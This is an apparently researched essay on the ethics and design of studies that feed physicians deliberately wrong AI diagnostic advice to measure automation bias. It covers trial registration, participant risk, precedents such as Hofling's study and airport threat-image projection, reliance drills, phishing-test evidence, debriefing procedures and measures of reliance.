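Researchers often register a trial publicly before it begins, to avoid suspicion that they changed the analysis to suit the results. The registration can reveal details that the consent form withholds. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) is a registry entry for a trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with help from ChatGPT. According to its public abstract, one group will receive recommendations "containing deliberately introduced errors in a subset of cases". The entry appeared on April 30, 2025, 20 days before the trial was due to start, so any physician who looked it up in that time could have learned to expect errors.

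The researchers entered the number of flawed cases, three out of six, in the registry's "Intervention (Hidden)" field and also kept their analysis plan out of public view. But they had already disclosed in the abstract the more important fact that some cases were flawed. Another public listing with the same ethics approval number, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, names the intervention as "ChatGPT-4o Recommendations with Hallucinations".

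Other websites copy these entries and can make them easier to understand. One site listed Lahore University of Management Sciences' later trial of accuracy figures and colour-coded signals as recruiting and summarised its purpose. On another site, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* explains in plain language that the trial tests whether doctors notice and reject incorrect suggestions.

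Suppose that 60% of physicians would normally accept a planted error, but one in ten has read the registration and rejects every planted error. The acceptance rate then falls to 54%. In a trial like the first one in Lahore, the comparison group receives no planted errors, but members who have read the registration may distrust correct advice and do worse as a result. Both effects make the planted errors look less harmful than they are. The leak did not completely hide the harm in the first Lahore trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which reports the results, found that the flawed recommendations made physicians' diagnoses less accurate.

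Researchers can prevent most leaks without giving up registration. They can choose a true but neutral title, such as "Physicians' use of AI recommendations in diagnosis", and leave the planted errors out of the public summary. They can put the full plan in a restricted field or a dated document that becomes public when recruitment ends, which still proves that they wrote it beforehand. Similarly, the Common Rule requires researchers to publish the consent form for a federally supported clinical trial after recruitment closes and no later than 60 days after the last participant's final visit. At the end of the session, before revealing anything, researchers should ask participants whether they had read or heard about the study, and report the results with and without those who had.

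## Justifying the method with professionals

The rules on deception are the same for a radiologist as for an online volunteer, but the radiologist has more to lose from a bad result. Researchers who recruit professionals usually argue that studies of novices can't show whether expertise protects people from wrong advice, and that many organisations justify using an AI system by pointing out that a doctor, pilot or lawyer checks its output.

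### Does the study need experts?

Expertise seems to protect people from wrong advice, though not reliably. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists coped with wrong suggestions better than inexperienced radiologists did, and in the aneurysm study false marks swayed the residents but not the neuroradiologists. But the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were also professionals. Researchers could not have found this pattern by testing students.

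Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after they consulted a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, but while 65 students improved, 26 got worse. Both groups gave the chatbot higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. Senior physicians might be able to tell, or they might only be more confident, and testing more students would not show which.

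This argument applies only when the answer to the research question depends on what participants know, so a researcher comparing two screen layouts can often start with volunteers. The task must also let experts use their knowledge, and the study needs enough experts, because a study too small to answer its question exposes professionals to risk for nothing. If each person judges one error, researchers need about 95 experts and 95 novices for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% acceptance. Fewer people are enough if each judges several errors, but the mammography experiment had only five very experienced readers and the aneurysm study three neuroradiologists.

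The argument from oversight is stronger. Suppose the wrist program is wrong on 4% of X-rays. If doctors follow half of its mistakes, 2% of patients get the wrong treatment, and if they follow a tenth, 0.4% do. A hospital that defends the program by saying a doctor checks every result may never have measured how often doctors catch its mistakes. Hunter and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which would have providers consider people's tendency to over-rely on high-risk systems when designing them. They also cite the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the human driver had paid more attention to the road.

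Even so, the argument holds only if the professional is the last check and somebody will act on the result. If a radiologist rereads every wrist X-ray the next morning, it may be more useful to study the radiologist than the emergency doctor. If managers would keep the program whatever the study found, the study cannot protect anyone. Neither argument shows that researchers have to lie or work with real patients.

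### What professionals and patients risk

Following bad advice in a study can matter more to a doctor than to a volunteer answering trivia questions, because a doctor's mistake on a fracture is evidence about how well she does her job. The best protection is to avoid creating evidence that can be traced to her. Researchers can store answers under random codes, keep no list linking codes to names, and publish only group results. In a small specialty they should also recruit from several hospitals, because colleagues could easily guess who the three neuroradiologists at one hospital were.

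Employers and regulators may ask for the scores. A promise not to share them is more reliable when no named record exists, so it matters who collects the data. Arrangements differ among phishing simulations, in which an employer sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) describes an Italian hospital where an outside consultancy kept the individual results and gave the hospital only summaries. In a Swiss experiment reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), the employer collected the data and gave the researchers a coded version, which protected employees' identities from the researchers but not from the employer. Some employees who failed a test received a warning that was copied to their manager.

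Junior staff may also find it hard to refuse. If the head of department supports a study and can see who attends, a resident may take part because she fears the consequences of refusing. Someone from outside the department should send the invitations, and nobody inside it should learn who accepted. Letting people take part alone, at a time they choose, makes it easier to keep their participation confidential.

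A study can also discourage people from using a useful tool. Hunter and colleagues warn that users who are caught accepting an error may over-correct, or turn to unmonitored AI systems on the internet. Researchers should tell participants which mistakes they planted and how often the real system errs, though people can continue to hold false beliefs after an explanation.

Once a study enters live work, it can harm patients who never agreed to it. A false "no fracture" result might send someone home with a broken wrist, or a colleague might find it in the patient's record a month later and believe it. Even a mistake that the doctor rejects takes up time while other patients wait. Researchers therefore need an interception step, which stops the wrong advice after the doctor has decided but before it affects the patient's care. They must also remove the false result from every record, exclude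 urgent cases and let staff suspend the study immediately. A doctor who knows that some results are planted may dismiss a real warning as a test, so staff need a rule to treat every result as real until the system marks it as planted.

### Four precedents

Researchers, trainers and security agencies have tested professionals with staged problems for decades.

| Precedent | What the professional met | What they knew beforehand | Main criticism |
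|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling's hospital study (1966) | A telephone order to give an excessive dose | Nothing | Nurses never consented, and some learned that they had been willing to endanger a patient |
| Unannounced actors posing as patients | An actor with rehearsed symptoms | Often, that an actor would come at some point in the next few months | Actors take appointments from real patients and may undergo unnecessary tests |
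| Concealed errors in medical simulation training | A colleague's scripted mistake, such as ordering the wrong dose for a mannequin | That the patient was not real | Trainees may stop trusting colleagues and instructors |
| Fake threats in airport baggage scans | A stored image of a gun or bomb added to a passenger's bag | That the software tests them regularly | Some images look fake, and the scores can affect people's jobs |

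Hofling's study is the hardest to defend. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses who had never met him while they were on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He told each nurse to give a patient a drug called Astroten at twice the maximum daily dose printed on its label. Nearly all set out to obey, although when Hofling asked other nurses what they would do, most said they would refuse. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, concludes that people in a real situation may act against their better judgment.

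The drug in Hofling's study was fictional, which protected the patients but may also have produced the result. Rank and Jacobson failed to replicate that result in 1977 with nurses who knew the drug. According to Simply Psychology, they thought that knowing what an overdose would do gave the nurses a reason they could cite for defying the doctor. The fictional drug deprived Hofling's nurses of the knowledge they would normally use to catch a dangerous order, just as the invented Lyndsay syndrome did with physicians.

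Actors posing as patients offer a better model, because a doctor who agrees in January to see an actor some time before June has consented to the deception in advance. Simulation training puts no patients at risk, but the trainee has to work afterwards with the person who gave the deliberately wrong order. A planted software error is less personal, though a trainee who accepts it in front of colleagues may be just as embarrassed.

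The airport system is the closest precedent for routine testing. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulators in many countries require it. Real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise go years without finding one. The software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-rays of a small share of bags, 2.9% at the European airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, she inspects the X-ray again with the fake image removed.

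The scores do reflect real ability. Buser and colleagues compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more fake threats were also more likely to find the real items. But the fake threats were easier to find, so a screener who detects 90% of them will probably detect fewer than 90% of real ones. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Screeners may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no fake threat.

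Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those who fall below a threshold. Such scores need to be reliable, meaning that differences between people reflect ability more than luck. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, on a scale from zero to one, if the score has consequences for an individual. Reaching that level took an average of 214 fake threats per screener.

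Airports can plant so many tests because missing one is harmless, since the bomb is not really in the bag. But if a study seeds a false "no fracture" into AI advice, a clinician who accepts it sends home a patient with a real fracture.

### Reliance drills at work

Hunter and colleagues nonetheless want organisations to plant mistakes in everyday work. They define a reliance drill as an exercise that deliberately makes a real AI system less effective, to test whether users try to follow its advice on problems they would solve better alone. The organisation chooses a mistake, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks whether it harmed anyone, and corrects any over-reliance. Correction starts with a warning and may progress to a course, a change in procedures or, in extreme cases, removing the AI.

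In their main example, an AI assistant drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails and inserts a small but important medical mistake in perhaps one draft in a thousand. During these drills, if a doctor tries to send the draft, the software blocks it and immediately corrects the doctor, so the patient receives nothing false. Doctors can suspend the drills when an email needs an urgent reply.

An unannounced drill during normal work shows most accurately how people behave, while a drill in a training room is safer but less realistic. Hunter and colleagues argue that the choice depends on how confident the organisation is that it can stop a drill before it causes serious harm. Time pressure, irreversible decisions and a lack of other safeguards reduce that confidence. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a dedicated training environment, because misleading an operator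 during live work is too dangerous.

The proposal has not yet been tested in a trial. Hunter and colleagues outline one in which about 150 medical students would answer exam questions with no AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted mistakes followed by feedback. A drill also doesn't show what the doctor would have written without AI, which their definition requires knowing. They simply assume that doctors' own emails are accurate.

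The plan to flag individual doctors is the weakest part, because drills are much better suited to monitoring a department than to judging the people in it. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day for 220 days a year would meet about 11 planted mistakes. If doctors differ from one another as much as the airport screeners did, a score based on 11 mistakes would have a reliability of about 0.17, so more than four fifths of the variation between doctors' scores would be chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take over 19 years. But a hospital with 100 such doctors would collect about 1,100 responses a year, enough to tell whether its staff as a whole were becoming less careful.

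### What phishing tests have achieved

Hunter and colleagues present phishing simulations as a possible business model for reliance drills. Phishing simulations have the advantage of being well studied, though much of the evidence is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports the most relevant trial, in which 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health were sent simulated phishing emails over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned each employee either to one of four kinds of training, shown whenever they clicked on a phishing link, or to a control group that saw only an error page.

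Phishing training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and 56% of employees failed at least one test. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. The results of a reliance drill would depend just as much on which mistake was planted.

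Other studies have had conflicting results on whether the training helps. *Phishing in Organizations*, a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), found that the usual training did not make people more resilient and could make them more susceptible. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, which covers 2.9 million fake emails at six hospitals, found that repeated campaigns were associated with lower odds of clicking. But clicks can fall because later emails are easier to recognise, so the UC San Diego trial, which had an untrained control group, is better evidence about training.

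The Swiss experiment suggests why any benefit is small. Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails to each of 4,554 employees. Among employees who failed at least once, 7.9% of those who received no feedback failed all three (about ten people), compared with 0.7% of those who saw a training page (about one) and 1.5% of those who received only a warning email (about two). The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the lesson. These counts are small, but the interviews support the conclusion, since most employees said they had closed the training page without reading it.

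People may also learn the wrong lesson from harmless failures. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. But clicking and then seeing the training page appeared to raise the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because people learned that nothing bad happened. One Swiss employee was "100% sure" that two of the emails were bad and opened them anyway. An interception step could have the same effect on doctors, who may check less if they believe that the software will stop their mistakes.

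Resentment seems to depend on the pretext and on what staff are used to. At the Italian hospital, which had never run a phishing simulation, one email in December 2019 offered a Christmas bonus that did not exist. Employees complained to their unions, the unions asked managers to intervene, and the hospital cancelled the rest of that campaign. Rizzoni and colleagues advise involving unions and human resources in planning, and telling staff what such tests will monitor. At the Swiss company, which had run phishing tests for years, most of the 25 employees interviewed approved of them, even though 20 had failed at least twice. But the company had invited about 200 people to an interview, and those who resented the tests may have stayed away.

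Doctors may resent reliance drills more than phishing tests, because in a drill the hospital corrupts a tool it has asked them to use, whereas a fake scam email imitates an outsider. Lain, Jost and colleagues suggest that companies replace surprise phishing tests with announced exercises, as happened with fire drills. A hospital could likewise schedule a session in which doctors look for mistakes in AI drafts. It would learn less about everyday vigilance, but it would deceive nobody, and the phishing evidence gives little reason to think that people learn from the surprise.

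### A decision for one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants its 40 emergency doctors to act on the wrist program's results at night without waiting for a radiologist. It mainly fears that the doctors will send patients home with fractures the program missed. It considers three designs (the figures are invented).

| | Vignettes | Simulation suite | Live tool with interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Read 60 archived X-rays, half with the program and half without | Work a two-hour mock shift with actors as patients | Treat real patients as usual |
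| Missed fractures | Eight, of which each doctor sees four with the program | One per doctor | The program hides one real fracture in 20, about 60 a year |
| Decisions on missed fractures with the program | 160 | 40 | 60 a year |
| Patients at risk | None | None | Everyone whose fracture the program hides |
| Main weakness | Doctors work undisturbed | Expensive, with few decisions | Safety depends on the interception step |

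An ethics committee could readily approve the vignettes because the archived patients have already been treated, the researchers can truthfully warn doctors that the program makes mistakes, and nobody needs to record names. If the archive contains eight fractures that the program missed, the researchers don't have to plant errors. Doctors who read an X-ray and make a decision are doing part of their actual job, whereas Hofling's nurses who expected to refuse were predicting their own behaviour. His study therefore doesn't show that answers on paper are worthless.

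The hospital should decide in advance what result would change its plans. Suppose the doctors miss 20% of these fractures without the program and 45% with it. The hospital should keep the radiologist without further study, since doctors are unlikely to be more careful on a busy night. If the figures are 20% and 22%, the vignettes do not settle the question. Participants in the flight-simulator experiments became complacent only when they had other work to do, so the doctors might miss more fractures during a real shift.

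That would justify the simulation suite, which adds interruptions, waiting patients and a ringing telephone. A committee could approve this too if doctors agree beforehand to unspecified surprises, no senior colleague watches, and someone explains the planted error to each doctor in private. The estimate will be rough. If 12 of the 40 doctors miss the fracture, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 18% to 45%. The suite is therefore useful for detecting a serious problem caused by a busy shift, but not for measuring a small one.

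The committee should refuse the live version. If doctors followed 30% of the planted mistakes, about 18 patients a year would go home with an untreated fracture unless the interception step caught the error. The software could ask the doctor to enter her decision and then restore the missing box, but she may already have told the patient that nothing is broken. The live test would also take nearly three years to collect as many decisions as the vignettes provide in one session per doctor. Because two safer designs are available, the hospital could not show that the risk was necessary.

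Drafted emails are a better candidate for a live drill, because the software controls whether they are sent. A committee might approve one if doctors had agreed to it beforehand, the drill excluded urgent messages, someone corrected each affected draft before it was sent, and managers saw only group results. But the proposal may never go to a committee. At UC San Diego Health, the fake emails were part of the hospital's own quality improvement work, and the university's review board ruled that analysing the anonymised results was not research on human subjects. A hospital could introduce reliance drills the same way, so its managers should ask for an independent review of the risk to patients even if no rule requires one.

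## Debriefing and after-effects

A doctor who accepted a false box in the wrist study may leave believing that a normal line in a bone is a fracture. Ethics rules generally require researchers to tell her afterwards what they hid. Telling her may not undo the effect, although researchers often assume it does, because people can keep repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it and can keep believing a claim after learning that someone made it up.

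### Errors that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to judge whether images of cells came from patients with an invented disease. Each image contained 2,500 cells, some dark and some light. For half of the participants, mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and for the other half, mostly light cells did. A simulated AI labelled each image positive or negative. It was right about every mixture except 40% dark and 60% light, which it always got wrong.

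The table shows how often people misjudged the images with that mixture.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With AI (85 people) | 22% | – |
| 1 | Alone (84) | 7% | – |
| 2 | With AI, then alone (100) | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout (99) | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | With AI, then alone (98) | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then with AI (99) | 7% | 37% |

The first experiment, with psychology students, showed only that the AI misled people while they were using it. (The paper also gives slightly lower figures for this experiment, 19% and 6%.) In the second, people recruited online used the AI and then judged another 25 images without it. They made about half as many of the AI's errors as before, but still more than three times as many as people who had never used it.

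In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, working alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors, as the researchers had expected it to. People who had judged 93% of these images correctly by themselves got 37% wrong once they had the AI, the same share as people who had used it from the start. Those who started with the AI hardly improved after losing it, although 81% of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in its advice.

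Individuals varied widely around these averages. If every participant with the AI in the second experiment had been equally likely (35%) to misjudge each image, individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 39 points, so some people must have followed the AI nearly every time while many others hardly ever did. Researchers' records show who followed the errors, and those people need the correction most.

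Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either needed time to start looking carefully again or had learned a wrong rule from the AI. Some evidence for a learned rule comes from five other images, included to test whether the AI's influence would extend to new cases. These images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer, and the AI had never labelled any like them. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its bias on an average of 2.91 of the five images, compared with 2.15 for people who had not. In the third, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65. Inattention alone would not make people favour the answer that matched the AI's bias, so some of them had probably learned the rule.

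The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts, because participants judged the unaided images straight after the others. They also don't show whether it survives a debriefing, because participants judged those images before anyone told them which labels had been wrong.

Later experiments have found the same effect. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* that people who had used a biased AI made more errors than a control group when they went on to work alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning beforehand helps. In the last of their three experiments, with 243 people, participants working alone misjudged 24% of the critical images if they had used the AI without a warning, 15% if they had used it after reading that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes,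 and 6% if they had never used it.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the after-effect, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either. Their second experiment, with 198 people, is better evidence. The warned group misjudged about 14% of these images when working alone, compared with about 28% for the unwarned group, and the groups differed significantly over the whole task.

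Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, but doctors may be susceptible too. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

### Beliefs that survive a correction

A false impression can persist even after a full explanation. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates false feedback that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained that the results had been assigned at random. Both the participants and their observers continued to judge the participants' ability by the false results. A "process" debriefing, in which the researchers also discussed how such impressions persist, generally removed participants' false beliefs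 about themselves.

A doctor in a seeded-error study could come away thinking that she reads X-rays badly. Researchers can tell her that they designed the AI's false box to be believable, and that her impression of her ability may outlast this explanation. But they can't tell her that her result was random, because she did accept the box.

A false belief is also harder to give up once a person has thought of reasons for it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, studied this with two invented case histories suggesting either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. They asked some participants to explain the link in writing before revealing that the cases were fictitious. A doctor who follows wrong advice and has to justify her diagnosis in writing does something similar, so the debriefing should refute her reasons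 as well as the conclusion.

More recent experiments have tested debriefings directly. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that false claims about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who never saw the claims. Standard debriefings worked more consistently against harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

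Clayton and colleagues then tested a stronger debriefing. Immediately after the researchers measured the effect of the false claims, participants read a detailed fact-check and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. Across two experiments with 4,772 people, this made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Because the researchers tested the fact-check and the button only together, either might account for most of the improvement. They also didn't test how long the improvement lasted, and some people may only have been repeating what they had just affirmed.

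The effect of a detailed correction can last at least a few days. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, told 123 adults a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. By the end of two interviews, 14% said they remembered the event and another 52% believed it had happened. The interviewer then explained that the researchers had invented it, why they had done so, and how memory can become distorted. The share who believed the story fell to 7% immediately and was 8% three days later. The share who remembered it fell more slowly, to 11% and then 6%, but most people who still had the memory no longer believed it.

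In *Debriefing works* (2023), Greene and Murphy followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and correcting each one. On average, people's ratings of how true the stories were had fallen from 29 to 21 out of 100. After a second debriefing, 22% still believed a story linking Ireland's contact-tracing app to the data firm Cambridge Analytica. Greene and Murphy had no comparison group because they were unwilling to leave anyone uncorrected, so some of the decline may be due to forgetting.

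None of these studies tested a debriefing about wrong AI advice. Mistaken beliefs about fractures are probably closer to the myth about toilets than to vaccine politics, since few doctors have strong feelings about where a fracture line runs. But a doctor may act on such a belief the next day, which is a good reason to check that the correction worked.

### A debriefing procedure

This procedure draws on the debriefings that worked best:

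1. As soon as the participant has made her last decision, show her each false item again and say that the advice was wrong.
2. Give the correct answer and the reason for it, pointing to the evidence in the case itself.
3. Say that the researchers built the errors to deceive, explain why they could not say so earlier, and mention that false impressions can outlast a correction.
4. State how often the real tool errs, separately from the error rate in the study.
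5. Offer to delete her data.
6. Test whether the correction took, by giving her new cases of the same kind without AI.
7. If the errors could affect how she treats patients, test her again about a week later.

Researchers often skip the specific corrections in the first two steps. Greene and Murphy cite a review in which fewer than a quarter of papers on misinformation reported a specific debriefing, although a general debriefing is typically not enough.

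The new cases in the sixth step test a participant's understanding better than asking her whether she has understood, because she may say yes out of politeness. If she repeats the AI's mistake, a researcher should go through the case with her. Researchers can also use these cases to test whether the debriefing works in general. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would judge the cases just before the debriefing and the other half just after, so everyone would be debriefed before leaving. The two error rates in Vicente and Matute's second experiment (2023) were 18% and 5%. If a debriefing could cut errors from the higher rate to the lower, about 60 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

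The offer to delete data has to come after the explanation, because until then the participant doesn't know what she agreed to. When researchers store answers without names, they can give her a random code to quote if she changes her mind later. Withdrawals can distort the results, since people who followed the errors have more reason to be embarrassed and so may be more likely to withdraw. If 50 of 100 participants accept an error and ten of those 50 withdraw, the acceptance rate falls from 50% to 44%. Researchers should report how many people withdrew. In the false-memory study by Greene and colleagues, nobody withdrew, although participants had two opportunities.

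### Participants who talk

Debriefing participants promptly protects them but may spoil the study, because they can warn colleagues who have yet to take part. In the false-memory study, 80% of those who answered the follow-up survey said they had not discussed the invented event with anyone other than the relative who had helped the researchers. People may talk more about a trick that concerns their work. Warned colleagues may reject every false box, which would lower the acceptance rate, just as reading a trial's registration beforehand does.

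Researchers can reduce the problem by testing a whole department within a few days and asking participants to keep quiet until a stated date. They can put the errors on different cases for different people, so that a tip about the third X-ray is useless. They can also compare early and late participants at each hospital to see whether acceptance fell.

If that is not enough, researchers can split the debriefing in two. At the end of each session, they tell the doctor which advice was wrong and why, and that the program is more accurate in ordinary use. They wait until every participant has finished before revealing that they planted the errors. A colleague who hears about the session then learns that the program can be wrong, but not that the study is about its mistakes. Researchers should not delay the medical corrections, because the doctor may see a similar wrist case on her next shift.

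### Distrust of a good tool

A debriefing can also make participants trust AI too little. The doctor has just seen the program fail on three X-rays out of ten. If she expects the same failure rate at work, she may ignore a tool that would have found fractures she missed. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias.

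Telling participants the AI's true accuracy may not stop them from overestimating how often it is wrong. In the first of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, the AI was wrong on 17% of images. Participants who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct later estimated its error rate at 35% on average, while those who had received no figure estimated 22%. Researchers should therefore ask participants how often they expect the real tool to be wrong, and correct any estimate that is far off. If the AI was simulated, researchers should explain that the program does not exist and that its mistakes are not evidence about any real product.

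Greater caution after a debriefing is not always a problem. A week after their debriefing, participants in Greene and Murphy's study were less likely to accept invented stories they had not seen before, while the share of true stories they remembered did not change significantly. However, the new stories came from researchers who had already fooled them, so participants may not have been as careful with other sources.

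### A sample debriefing

This text is for a doctor who has just finished the wrist study and can see the three altered X-rays on the screen. The image numbers and the program's test results are invented.

> We deliberately made some of the advice you saw today false. On X-rays 3 and 6, we drew a box around a healthy bone. The line in X-ray 3 is the scar of a closed growth plate, and the line in X-ray 6 is where the edges of two bones overlap. On X-ray 9, we removed the box from a broken scaphoid. The break is the thin dark line across the middle of the bone, and a CT scan confirmed it. We wanted to know how doctors respond when a program is wrong. If we had told you beforehand, you might have checked its advice more closely than usual. We designed these mistakes to be believable, so accepting one does not mean that you read X-rays badly. First impressions can persist even after a correction,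 so please look at all three images again. The real program is wrong much less often. In a test on 1,000 ordinary wrist X-rays, it missed 15 fractures and marked 25 healthy wrists as broken. You can delete your answers now, or by sending us the code below before 30 June. If you do, you will still be paid, and we will not tell your employer. Please click to confirm that you know the advice on X-rays 3, 6 and 9 was false. We will then ask you to read four new X-rays without the program, so that we can check whether our explanation was clear, and we will email you four more in a week. We keep your email address separate from your answers. Some of your colleagues have not taken part yet, so please do not discuss the false advice with them until 30 June. If you have questions or concerns, you can call the lead researcher at the number below.

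## Measuring reliance and attributing the effect

Researchers can score the same decisions in several ways, and their choice of measure may determine whether a doctor looks careless. Researchers also have to choose what to compare the score with. A trial can show convincingly that wrong advice lowered accuracy but leave unclear how much harm the advice did.

### Four measures of the same decisions

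Suppose two doctors each read 40 wrist X-rays. For each X-ray, they write down an answer, see the program's advice and then give a final answer. The advice is wrong on 12 of the 40. The table shows the scores for their decisions on four measures (the figures are invented).

| Measure | Formula | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Wrong suggestions followed ÷ all wrong suggestions | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
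| Switch rate | Answers changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's | 8 of 15 (53%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ wrong first answers followed by correct advice | 4 of 5 (80%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first answers followed by wrong advice | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

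The formula for the switch rate comes from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which calls it the switch fraction. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two relative measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions.

The two doctors have the same acceptance rate, but the program misled only Doctor A. Doctor B had already misread the six X-rays on which he accepted wrong advice, so he showed no over-reliance in the narrow sense. Doctor A gave up four right answers and corrected four wrong ones, so she started and finished with 33 right answers. Doctor B went from 20 to 27. The switch rate does not show this difference because it counts good and bad changes alike.

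Researchers should report the two relative measures together, because someone who always follows the AI has perfect relative AI reliance and someone who always ignores it has perfect relative self-reliance. Researchers should also report the counts, because a skilled participant may give very few wrong first answers. Doctor A's 80%, for example, is based on five X-rays. On questions with more than two options, a participant and the AI can choose different wrong answers, and neither relative measure includes those cases.

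Studies can give the same behavior different names, so a measure's formula is a better guide than its name. Suppose a doctor replaces a wrong first answer with the AI's correct one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares definitions and reports that the traditional scheme classes this as appropriate reliance, while a scheme concerned with technology's dominance over its users classes it as "beneficial over-reliance". Final accuracy was the most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It was used in 16 of them, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

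### Asking for an answer first

Without first answers, researchers could calculate only the acceptance rate. A first answer also gives them an unaided baseline from the same person on the same case. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from people who see it straight away.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each participant read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which contradicted the testimony in the third case. One group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed that rating. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's rating before giving their own judgment.

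In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. This difference measures how much harm the wrong rating did. It doesn't show that answering first protects people, because the first group hadn't yet seen the AI's mistake. Once they had, only 43.2% of them gave the right rating, which was not significantly higher than the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

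In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, and the AI rated three of them wrongly. Among those who saw the AI's ratings before answering, 24.2% followed at least one wrong rating, compared with 21.1% of those who answered first. In the same two groups, 29.5% and 31.3% got all three cases right. Answering first made no detectable difference to how people used the advice.

The first experiment also shows how an acceptance rate can miss harm. Of the 74 people who answered first, only ten ended up with the AI's wrong rating, yet the number who were right fell from 49 to 32. At least seven people must therefore have abandoned a right answer for "medium", which the acceptance rate doesn't count. When answers lie on a numerical scale, researchers can use the weight of advice instead:

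(final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a doctor estimates a 20% chance of a fracture, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 50%, the doctor has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Other researchers have found that order does matter. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice followed it less often than those who saw it first. Xu and colleagues reported similar results in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, after testing an AI dermatology tool with nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university department, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before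 forming their own judgment. Physicians did too, especially when a language model's explanation came with the recommendation, although wrong advice had not lowered their overall accuracy.

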